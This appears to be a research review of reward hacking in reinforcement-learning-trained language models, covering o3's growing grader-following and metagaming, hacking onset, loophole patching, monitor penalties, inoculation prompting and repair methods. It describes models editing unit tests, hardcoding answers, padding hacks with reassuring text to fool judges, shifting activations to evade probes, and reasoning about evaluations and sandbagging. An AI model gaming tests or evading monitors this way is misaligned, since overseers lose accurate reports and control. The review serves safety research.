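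If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. One that ignored both graders and users would have a gap of zero, because its two copies would write comprehensions equally often.

Suppose the model follows the grader's preference in a share g of attempts and the rival's in a share u. In the rest, it ignores both and uses comprehensions at a habitual rate b. The first copy then uses comprehensions at a rate of g + (1 − g − u)b, and the second at a rate of u + (1 − g − u)b. The gap is g − u, because the habitual term is the same in both rates and cancels out.

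For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. A model that already writes comprehensions 95 percent of the time can increase its rate by at most 5 percentage points, however strong its tendency to follow the grader, and log-odds correct for this. In the example, the gap in log-odds is about 2.2.

### Why one belief isn't enough

If researchers taught a model only that the grader prefers comprehensions, and it began to write more of them, they couldn't conclude that it was seeking reward. The model might have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the training documents might have made it use comprehensions more often just by mentioning them.

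The researchers ran into the first problem when they tried single beliefs on their sycophantic versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known authority. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. It reasoned that leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please leadership.

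This inference fails when the documents set two authorities against each other. Both copies' documents also cover the two styles equally often, so the second problem should largely cancel out. On short Python tasks, the contrastive method identified the right authority for all three sycophantic versions. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

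### The gap across the o3 run

The researchers measured four evenly spaced checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run, before any safety training. Besides comprehensions, they looked at whether the model used single or double quotation marks and whether its code handled errors or stopped when one occurred. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law against each other in every possible pair, which required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

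The copies then worked through 14 coding evaluations. Ten placed the coding task within an alignment dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, because the researchers expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The researchers scored only the code's style, not whether the model behaved well.

On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities rose from the earliest checkpoint to the last. The gaps among those three stayed near zero or changed much less, which suggests that o3 hadn't just become more responsive to any authority it read about. Another possibility is that o3 became less responsive to all three at once, which would widen the grader's lead without any growth in the motive to please it. The comparison with EU law makes this less likely, since a coding model was probably never very responsive to a fictional regulation.

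The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on the evaluation where the model promises not to use a restricted tool. On an evaluation built around ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably fell. For the average over all 14 evaluations, Højmark and colleagues put the probability of an increase at 1.000 against every rival. That figure accounts for the limited number of answers they sampled, but not for how much the results might vary between RL runs.

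The researchers also applied the method to honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time at the early checkpoint and 87 percent at the late one, while the second went from 24 to 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The gap was also small early and large late in a second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

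Under the three-way split described above, these results imply that 16 to 40 percent of early attempts followed the grader, compared with 78 to 87 percent of late ones. These are ranges because it is unclear why some copies broke their promise even though they believed the grader wanted honesty. They may have been following leadership or acting out of habit.

On these figures, alternatives to grader-following were still common enough at the late checkpoint for RL to reinforce them. But the attempts that didn't follow the grader may not have come from a wish to be honest, and in some of them the model may just not have recalled the documents. The evaluation also closely resembled the situations in the documents, so grader-following at the late checkpoint may well be less common on ordinary tasks.

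### Could a fixed motive produce a growing gap?

A proponent of early crystallisation could reply that o3's motive to please the grader was equally strong at every checkpoint, but that o3 got better at acting on it. An early checkpoint might learn that graders like comprehensions and then fail to recall this while writing code. The flat gaps among the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model motivated only by the grader's approval would have no preference among the others, however skilled it became.

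Some evidence supports this explanation. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often while working. On the ten alignment-related evaluations, among the attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned those contents rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent.

The researchers therefore recalculated the gap using only attempts in which the model correctly recalled at least one authority's preference in its reasoning and confused none. The gap still rose against all three rivals, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of those ten evaluations, and none on several, so the result is based on little data.

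The honesty experiment is better evidence against a fixed motive. The early checkpoint did respond to the documents, since it broke promises much less often than before under both beliefs about what the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. Which belief the checkpoint was given made only a modest difference, but this doesn't seem to be because it couldn't use the documents.

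Better recall may also be part of the motive. After training on documents about both authorities, the version of gpt-oss-120b that was loyal to leadership stated the EU's preference correctly only 27 percent of the time, but it did so every time when trained on the EU documents alone. Models apparently recall the preferences of the authority they favour more readily. If o3 increasingly thought of the grader's preferences while coding, that could be a sign that it cared about them more.

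The increase remained when the researchers compared attempts with reasoning of similar length. They also considered whether the idea that OpenAI's leadership would care about quotation marks had become less plausible to later checkpoints, but the late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic for all four authorities. They haven't yet tested a rival authority closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide, so part of the increase may come from a growing association between graders and programming.

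### Signs of the motive at the early checkpoint

A motive that forms early in training can still change later. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in about 40 percent.

Højmark and colleagues also tried a version of the contrastive test that takes fewer resources, stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints tended to favour the grader's preferences, but on many comparisons the early one did so more strongly. Metagaming increased over the same run, so the researchers think the late checkpoint more often treated the prompt as a test, which made its choices harder to interpret. It was also worse at following instructions in general.

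They favor the SDF result partly because they expected, on theoretical grounds, that RL would increase reward-seeking. They concede that the flat or falling signals fit either view, so the evidence that the motive kept growing comes mostly from contrastive SDF.

### Reinforcement learning on finished models

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. Averaged over the three rivals, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

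The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models that used them had apparently learned something broader than a few tricks. Redwood's researchers independently had the impression that Kimi K2.5 absorbed the training less strongly. The documents may also suit Kimi K2.5 less well, because a different company made it and there is no obvious reason for the wishes of OpenAI's leadership to influence it.

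Both models had already been through their developers' own training. More RL still changed gpt-oss-120b's attitude to graders a lot, which suggests that the earlier training hadn't made it permanent. But the new RL reinforced a tendency the model already had, whereas a late countermeasure has to counteract one.

### Limits of a measurement that retrains the model

Contrastive SDF changes the model it is used to measure. In held-out cases, the sycophantic versions of gpt-oss-120b did what their favoured authority wanted about 70 percent of the time before training on the documents and between 37 and 46 percent afterwards, though they still favoured that authority about three times as often as either of the others. Similarly, the gpt-oss-120b hacker hardly ever edited test files after training on the documents, but it still got an impossible test to pass in 39 percent of attempts, compared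 with 16 percent for the original model.

Training on documents about coding style was enough to weaken a preference, which could be mildly encouraging for late countermeasures. But a preference that forms over a long RL run may be harder to weaken than one that comes from a little fine-tuning.

The o3 results come from one run, and the honesty comparison uses only two of its checkpoints, which is too few to tell whether grader-following was levelling off by the end. The researchers trained only one copy for each combination of checkpoint, style and beliefs. But when they repeated one combination five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most 6 points.

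The study doesn't include an o3 checkpoint after safety training, so it can't show whether that training reduced the gap. The study tested gpt-5.5, which had been through safety training, but only with preferences stated in the prompt. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, gpt-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over leadership by 19. Adding a one-line label that made the task look like a test changed these figures to −5 and −9. The result depends too much on the wording to show what safety training did.

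The study also doesn't explain why the gap grew. The researchers didn't compare exploitable tasks with hardened ones, so the growth may have come from loopholes or from ordinary tasks on which working out what the checker rewards helps a model score well. Closing loopholes would stop the growth only if loopholes caused it.

### What determines when hacking takes over

Researchers can track hacking more easily than the motive behind it, so they can repeat whole training runs and see what changes their course. For *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues recorded 325 RL runs of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on LeetCode problems. In most runs, the model could write its own version of the function that ran the tests. In the others, it could see a few example tests and hardcode the answers to them. The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first training step when at least half of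 the attempts are hacks.

A model that hacked more at the start didn't necessarily reach onset sooner, and sometimes took much longer. Runs that started from the same model also reached onset at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems.

More attempts per problem can make onset earlier, probably because a rare hack is then more likely to turn up. A hack that occurs once in 1,000 attempts appears in about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts, but in about 6 percent of groups of 64. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with a hack.

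The effect of the learning rate is weaker evidence about crystallisation, because a lower rate slows down everything the model learns. Onset also varies by chance. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset in five other runs with identical settings, the prediction was off by 24 percent on average.

They also built a simulator to predict onset without doing the training. For each problem, it keeps track of the probabilities that the next attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of attempts and then updates these probabilities. In simplified form, the rule is

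S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t)·S_t + β(B_t)

where S_t holds the probabilities at step t and B_t is the batch. The α term strengthens or weakens a behaviour in proportion to how common it already is, as in the two-strategy calculation. The β term adds a change that doesn't depend on this, so success with a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another where the model has hardly tried it.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight settings, with an average error of 11 percent. They then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same pool of problems. In real training, onset came nearly twice as late with these orders as with four standard ones, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset.

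At the start of the runs with visible examples, many attempts passed the examples with a program that was simply wrong, and clear hardcoding was much rarer. Hardcoding still became the dominant behaviour, so starting rates can be a poor guide to which behaviour will dominate later.

For these models, then, the starting tendency didn't determine when hacking would take over, and developers could delay it considerably through choices about the rest of training. But those choices may only delay hacking, since two orders of the same problems could reach the halfway mark at different times and still end with the same amount of hacking, as one would expect if only total selection mattered. Deng and colleagues also didn't test closing the loopholes after onset. And they measured hacks rather than motives, so a model might have become a reward-seeker long before half its attempts were hacks, or might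 never have become one.

Together, the two studies count against the strongest form of early crystallisation, in which the first part of RL settles how strongly the model will seek reward. The evidence better fits a weaker form, in which early training may give a model a tendency to follow its grader and later training may then strengthen it. The o3 checkpoints are consistent with this, since grader-following was already present early and much stronger late. But growth late in training doesn't show that the motive can also be weakened, and neither study tried to reverse it.

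Even so, continued growth gives developers a reason to act partway through a run. If reward-seeking and honest work score equally well after hardening, the share of reward-seeking should stay roughly the same. If loopholes caused the growth in o3 and the honesty evaluation is representative, hardening at the early checkpoint would have left at most 40 percent of attempts following the grader, compared with at least 78 percent at the late checkpoint.

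## Experiments that try to remove or prevent reward hacking

Developers already harden training tasks partway through a run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments, although they had audited the environments beforehand. One open environment had returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had exposed the correct solution through its version history.

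A fix can reduce reward hacking without changing the model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environments used to test already trained models lowered the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success stayed near 83 percent. To learn how hardening affects a model's habits or motives, researchers have to continue training the model after the fix and then give it a new chance to hack.

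### Changing the grader halfway through a run

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with a grader that ran an incomplete set of tests and had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers used a separate, complete set of tests to check which programs were correct, but at first these tests did not affect the reward.

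The researchers studied a capability they call PRIME, after the paper's title. A model with this capability can judge whether a program is correct, predict whether a flawed grader would accept it, and explain how a wrong program could pass the grader. To measure it, the researchers showed every checkpoint the same tasks and finished programs, and asked one question about each ability. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacked programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

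The three abilities emerged at about steps 27, 47 and 103, and sustained hacking began only at about step 164. The PRIME score also helped predict hacking. Checkpoints that hacked in under 5 percent of attempts but had a high score were hacking in 37 percent of attempts 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of attempts but had a low score reached only 25 percent.

At about step 180, when 40 percent of attempts were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the model about the change. They graded one copy on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, and nearly half of its programs passed both sets of tests. Its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps the researchers brought back the flawed grader, and sustained hacking returned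 in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to emerge in the original run.

The two-strategy calculation predicts the drop in hacking, because hacks score much worse than honest work on complete tests. The few remaining hacks might explain the fast return, although it looks like a sign of masking. Under the simple policy gradient, with a constant reward advantage, a strategy that starts at 0.4 percent of attempts takes about 7.5 times as long to reach 25 percent as one that starts at 3 percent, which matches the ratio of 164 steps to 22. If the model hacked in 0.4 percent of attempts or fewer when training began, its hacking could have returned this quickly without any hidden motive.

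The PRIME score measures a capability, not a motive. An honest code reviewer needs all three abilities, and training on complete tests creates no pressure to lose them. Greater knowledge of exploits also doesn't always lead to more hacking. Among the 7–8B models that the researchers compared, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

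Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the model's internal activity. For each ability, they averaged the activity on examples that scored high, subtracted the average on examples that scored low, and so obtained a direction v. They could then remove that direction from the activity h while the model worked:

h′ = h − α·(v·h/‖v‖²)·v

where α sets the strength of the removal. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing control directions did. Coding accuracy without a grader barely changed, from 61 to 59 percent. This is better evidence than the answers alone, because it shows that the model used these representations when it hacked. But the change also reduced the number of programs that passed the flawed tests by solving part of the task, and it increased ordinary failures. The model had apparently become worse at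 satisfying a grader by any route, which doesn't reveal whether it had wanted to.

In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the loopholes and left the third open. Within 60 steps, 49 to 61 percent of attempts exploited the open one. The model's ability to explain that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more often. A reward-seeking model would switch loopholes like this, but so would a model with three separate habits if two of them had stopped earning reward.

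Closing all three loopholes while keeping the incomplete tests also left the PRIME score near 0.73. Only random rewards lowered it, to about 0.15, the level in honest models. The researchers conclude that the capability fades only when the reward is incoherent. Random updates may also have damaged the model's general ability to analyse code.

This experiment is the closest to the late hardening this report is about, but the change came only about 16 steps after sustained hacking began. A model that had hacked in nearly every attempt for thousands of steps might respond much more slowly.

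The experiment also used graders whose flaws the researchers knew, whereas developers usually patch one loophole at a time. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated repeated patching over 100 rounds of training in five environments, and new loopholes kept accumulating throughout. Many patches addressed how an exploit looked rather than how it worked, so later outputs often used the same mechanism in a less obvious form. After such a patch, a drop in recognisable hacks could simply mean that the remaining ones are harder to recognise.

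### Repairing a finished model

Developers can also discover reward hacking after training has ended. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model stands in for human raters. Such models may learn that long answers score well, or that refusing a harmless request is safer than answering it.

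The method first reconstructs a reward that would explain how RLHF changed the model. If π₀ is the model before RLHF and π_E the model afterwards, the reconstructed reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = β·log(π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + C(x)

where β is a scaling constant and C(x) doesn't depend on the response. Responses that RLHF made more likely get a higher reward. In practice, the researchers trained a separate network to pick out the later model's response from a set that otherwise came from the earlier model. They then broke this network's score into many small features and looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to known hacks.

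After identifying the suspicious features, the researchers fine-tuned the model again. They tried leaving those features out of the reward, subtracting them as a penalty, and capping their total contribution. They also tried sampling several answers per prompt and training the model to imitate the cleanest. The penalty worked well in all three test cases. In a test of excessive caution, for example, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones. Imitating the cleanest answers gave about 80 percent of the benefit with half the computation.

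Further training can correct learned behaviour even after RLHF is complete, which is encouraging for late countermeasures against narrow habits such as padding answers. But the method requires 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem, so developers must already know roughly what to look for.

The reconstructed reward is calculated only from the probabilities of the model's outputs, so it can't identify the model's motive. Two models that wrote the same things would have the same reconstructed reward, even if one wrote long answers because it likes detail and the other because graders do. To check whether the repair only masked the habit, researchers could train the repaired model with the flawed reward model again and see how quickly the habit returns.

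Researchers would also need to test a repair on hacks it didn't cover. Denison and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that learn simple forms of reward hacking can generalise to more complex ones. A repair that stops a model from padding its answers may therefore leave a related tendency in place on other tasks.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Training a model to imitate its own best answers rests on the assumption that answers without reward hacking won't teach it to hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested this assumption on GPT-4o-mini. The model had to solve coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. It could pass them all only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

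The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it hacked in 28 percent of its answers. They then sampled up to ten answers per problem and removed the hacks, using a language model as a judge and checking many answers by hand, which left 146 honest answers. They fine-tuned the model on these answers, including the reasoning, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking. They call this change of prompt re-contextualization.

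The model then hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer in its training data was honest. It hacked less when the researchers left the original instruction in place during fine-tuning.

The reasoning in the training data probably explains much of the difference. It mentioned test cases in half of the honest answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, the model considered writing conditions to work around the bad test but wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning on this data without the instruction taught the model to think about tests when nobody had asked it to.

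The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, it led to more hacking than training on honest answers without the swap. The extra attention to tests seems to outweigh the effect of the honest answers only in models that rarely hack. Late countermeasures normally deal with models that hack often, so rewarding only honest work should still help, but it may help less if the model's reasoning remains focused on the grader.

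Turner, who suggested the experiment, saw the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an answer. A commenter pointed out that it supports a weaker claim, that fine-tuning on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more common. The fine-tuning might not strengthen the hidden computation that produced an answer, and may instead teach the model an easier way to produce the same words. This difference matters for reward-seekers that never mention the grader. Fine-tuning on the answers alone would help separate the two claims, and the researcher who ran the experiment agreed that it would be valuable.

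Another commenter asked whether the hacking would survive further ordinary RL with every hack filtered out. The discussion contains no result, but the answer would bear directly on path dependence. As a rough calculation, suppose the model reasons about the tests in half of its attempts, and hacks in 30 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. After filtering, about 42 percent of the remaining attempts include reasoning about the tests, so training on them should make that reasoning less common. But if the model learns to think about the tests and then answer honestly every time, filtering no longer favours either kind of reasoning.

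The experiment measured behaviour, and it used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. The researchers don't think swapped prompts explain why frontier models hack today.

### Penalties and screening during reinforcement learning

When engineers can't close a loophole, they can monitor the model's attempts and penalise those that look like hacks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this from the start of training on Qwen3-4B. Their main task was again coding problems in which the model could overwrite the test function. They ran each version ten times. The monitor in some runs was a language model acting as a judge, and in others it was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

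With simple penalties, the model still learned to hack in most runs. In runs monitored by a probe, the model first settled on hacks that the probe had misclassified from the beginning. Later, its internal activity also shifted so that the probe detected fewer hacks. In runs monitored by a judge, the model learned to surround its hacks with reassuring explanations, which made the judge less accurate. Three other judges that had played no part in training also lost about a third of their accuracy on hacks from these runs.

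The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. The researchers simulated unreliable monitors by flipping correct labels at random. A simulated monitor with 70 percent accuracy worked at least as well as the real monitors, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. Random errors follow no pattern, so the model can't learn to exploit them. With a 90 percent accurate simulated monitor, hacking earned less on average than an honest attempt, about 0.8 compared with about 1.25.

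A monitor that affects the reward becomes one more grader that the model can learn to evade, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) also argues. Wong and colleagues found no penalty strength that avoided this problem. Light penalties had little effect, while stronger ones suppressed more hacking but made evasion a larger part of what training rewarded. At the strongest penalty, 40 percent of runs broke down and produced almost nothing but wrong answers. They also tried screening, which drops flagged attempts from the update without penalising them. Screening with a probe prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model still learned hacks that the probe missed. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

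One result resembles masking. The researchers trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, then used it to penalise hacking in new runs. The penalty suppressed hacking in runs with a new random order of problems, but the model's internal activity still shifted away from what the probe could detect. A developer who looked only at behaviour would conclude that the penalty had worked. The shift shows that training can weaken a detector even while hacking stays low, but it doesn't show that the model had a motive to hack.

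Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Without one, every run on the hard problems learned to hack, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easy ones. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy problems. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so easier problems did more than delay hacking. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first can make hacking start earlier, which suggests that a model needs regular chances to succeed honestly throughout training.

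The researchers then combined easier problems, more sensitive monitors, and either screening or a better judge. In a medical task where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, this reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge eliminated the extra hacking, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. No method in the study fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. These results concern only behaviour, and the model answered without written reasoning, so they don't show how monitoring affects a model's reasoning about its grader.

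### Using internal signals to change the reward

*From Rebound to Remedy* describes a countermeasure that uses the model's internal activity without training a classifier on hacks. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, in which one sentence describes someone taking a shortcut and the other describes them doing the job properly. In one pair, a worker either closes support tickets without solving anything or fixes the underlying problem. The researchers used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. During RL, they reduced the reward of attempts that scored above average on this direction.

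They applied this to Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on coding problems where the models could rewrite the test function. The table shows how often each model hacked after training when it still had access to the tests, and how many problems Phi-4-mini solved without access.

| Measure during RL | Phi-4-mini hacking | Llama-3.2-3B hacking | Problems Phi-4-mini solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
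| Remove the shortcut direction while the model answers | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Reduce reward by shortcut score | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 1.9% | 15.2% |

The best method still left roughly eight to ten times as much hacking as closing the loophole from the start. Its success also depended heavily on the size of the reduction. In the most effective version, an attempt with an above-average score z earned

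r′ = r·(1 − α·σ(z))

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. A successful hack normally earned 3.5, and a program that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. With α = 1 and z = 1, the hack still earned about 0.94, so it remained better than failing. With α = 2, any above-average score turned the reward negative. The hacking rate of Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0 to 24.9 percent between these two settings.

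In the internal measurements, the shortcut direction distinguished hacks from other attempts very well. Activation along a direction for awareness of being evaluated rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed nearly flat in Llama. The researchers interpret these results as evidence of opportunistic shortcut-taking more than deliberate reasoning about an evaluator. If they are right, these models hacked rewards without being reward-seekers, so the countermeasure's success shows little about how it would affect a reward-seeker.

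In the runs without mitigation, both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but usually wrote new tests that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps. Because they solved few, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that always passed. When the researchers made the problems easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to hacking. A developer who measured hacking during the honest phase might have thought it had stopped for good.

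Gradient routing tries to confine the effects of hacks to a part of the network that developers can later remove. Updates from flagged attempts go into that part, so training doesn't have to punish the model for hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this with a very small model in six toy environments, where the monitor missed some hacks. It didn't always work, and in an addition task the trained model hacked about 60 percent of the time when the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could detect. Gradient routing has to start before the model learns the hacks, since it can't easily isolate a habit that has already spread through the network.

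### Changing what a rewarded hack teaches

Developers can also leave the loophole open and use inoculation prompting, which permits hacking during training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives two examples of such prompts. In one, developers ask the model to hack at every opportunity, explaining that this helps them test their environments. In the other, they tell it that the only goal is to make the grading script pass. A hack then counts as following instructions, so rewarding it should do less to strengthen a tendency to cheat or deceive. Developers leave the permission out in deployment.

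In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found that two models hacked almost every time when a prompt pointed out the loophole and hardly ever once that prompt was removed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation prompting with penalties for detected hacks on Qwen3-4B. The best interventions kept performance close to that of a model trained without loopholes and did not significantly increase hacking, though results varied between runs.

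Other results are less encouraging. *Steering RL Training* found that models still hacked after training with inoculation prompts. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* cites this result and Anthropic's finding that inoculated models still became somewhat misaligned more generally. It suggests that inoculation prompting may become less effective as training continues. If every prompt permits hacking, the model gains nothing by reading the permission, so RL may favour a model that hacks without checking for it.

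Inoculation prompting would work less well if developers added the permission to hack late in training, for example after a model had hacked its way through ten thousand tasks. The model would already hack without the permission, so training would be unlikely to link the habit to the new prompt. Inoculation prompting also encourages more hacking during training, which gives the model less practice at the intended task.

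Recontextualization can be used as a countermeasure by swapping the prompts in the opposite direction from the perfect-labels experiment. The model produces its attempts under a prompt that discourages hacking, and developers then train it as if it had been responding to a prompt that allows hacking. This is meant to make the model work honestly by default, even when it has permission to hack. Unlike inoculation prompting, it doesn't encourage hacking while the model produces its attempts. But training on a different prompt from the one that produced the attempts could be less efficient. A model that has already learned to ignore instructions about hacking would also still hack under the discouraging prompt.

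Developers can try to give a model good values before RL begins. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested versions of gpt-oss-20b that had gone through three stages of character training, followed by RL on hackable coding tasks. The character training did not prevent reward hacking. However, the tests measured behaviour and included coding problems that a model could pass only by hacking or special-casing. A model might keep some of its earlier values and still hack when it has no other way to pass.

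Redwood Research expects flawed training to strengthen some unwanted motive, and proposes choosing a safe one in advance. It calls this a "spillway", after the channel that releases excess water from a dam in a controlled way. Before most of the model's RL, developers would teach it to want a high score on the current task and to believe what they say about scoring. When the model hacks, training should then strengthen this desire for a score instead of something more dangerous, such as a wish for long-term power.

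In deployment, developers would tell the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. If the model believes them, it has nothing to gain from a hack. For example, a model that can't fix a script could make the program exit early to pass the tests, but with its score guaranteed, it loses nothing by telling the user that it failed. The reassurance wouldn't stop a model that adds an early exit out of habit, because that model isn't acting to raise its score.

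Redwood Research suggests that accurate rewards on a few tasks might train away hacking reflexes. This late countermeasure would target individual hacks and deliberately leave the reward-seeking motive in place. The drawbacks could be considerable. Making score-seeking acceptable may cause the model to hack earlier and more often. It may also tie the model's new skills to the desire for a score, so that the model makes less effort once its score is guaranteed.

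The proposal also depends on some good motives remaining after RL, because a model whose score is guaranteed has to act on other motives. If score-seeking has displaced those good motives, developers may struggle to restore them with later alignment training. Redwood Research lists this as a major uncertainty and had no experimental results when it published the proposal.

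## What safety training did to reward-oriented reasoning in OpenAI's o3

OpenAI gave o3 safety training after capabilities-focused RL, which is the order that worries pessimists. The model reasoned more about graders as the RL went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed this reasoning through part of the RL run and compared it with the released model. This makes o3 the best-documented case of late safety training on a model that already reasoned a lot about its graders. The researchers had to infer the model's motives from what it wrote and did.

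### What grew before safety training

The researchers used a language model to look for metagaming, counting only reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario. In one transcript, the late RL checkpoint is instructed not to use code for its calculations. It considers running code in its private reasoning anyway and checks whether anyone could tell. It then notes that the tool calls would be visible and follows the instruction, apparently because someone might notice if it didn't.

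Stated awareness of being in an alignment test is a narrower category than metagaming, since a model can metagame without stating that it is in a test. During the RL run, the share of alignment evaluation samples in which o3 stated this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though the run included no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero on capabilities evaluations, so o3 wasn't simply learning to call every task an alignment test. Metagaming overall rose on both kinds of evaluation.

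Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test where the model can falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length. o3 also didn't become significantly better at telling real transcripts from evaluations when the researchers asked it afterwards. It may have become more inclined to think about tests without becoming better at recognising them.

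What the model stood to lose also affected how much it talked about being evaluated. In one test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. It talked about being evaluated more and more over the RL run. There was no such increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold blocked deployment, even though they had again told the model that it was in an evaluation. Under the reversed rule, answering well doesn't conflict with being deployed, so the model has less to reason about.

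Late in the run, o3 more often searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. It also used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for overseers that the task never mentioned, which the researchers noticed only by reading many transcripts by hand. A monitor that misses these words could undercount metagaming. Schoen thinks safety training made o3's reasoning harder to read, which may make the undercounting worse.

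### Growth without many successful hacks

Over the same period of RL, the observed rate of successful reward hacking in o3 stayed very low across all training environments, whereas hacking rose sharply in *Steering RL Training*. Reasoning about graders still increased in o3, which complicates the idea that a model learns to seek reward because its hacks are rewarded.

Ordinary tasks, rather than exploitable ones, may have encouraged the reasoning about reward. Developers often score code with hidden tests, and a model that reasons about what those tests might check will sometimes handle an unusual input it would otherwise have missed. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a successful hack, while thinking about hidden tests turns one honest attempt in 50 from a failure into a success. Thinking about graders would then earn 20 times as much reward through honest work as through hacking, so closing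 every loophole would remove only about 5 percent of the incentive for it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise think metagaming may be broadly useful for getting high reward, so large amounts of RL could keep selecting for it in capable models. If so, hardening the tasks halfway through o3's run might have done little to stop the growth in grader-following that Højmark and colleagues measured with contrastive SDF.

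Hacks could still have contributed. The researchers may have missed some. They also studied only a portion of the RL run, so hacks rewarded earlier may have started the habit. Even a very low rate of hacking can produce many rewarded hacks over a long enough run.

The model's reasoning also didn't resemble that of models with emergent misalignment, which become broadly malicious after learning a narrow form of bad behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no transcript in which o3 adopted a villainous character. They also ran some of the evaluations that had revealed broad misalignment in a reward-hacking model at Anthropic, and found none in o3. Developers who looked only for malice would have missed what was changing in o3.

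### From the late checkpoint to the released model

The table shows how often o3 metagamed in three of the alignment tests before safety training and after release.

| Test | Late RL checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
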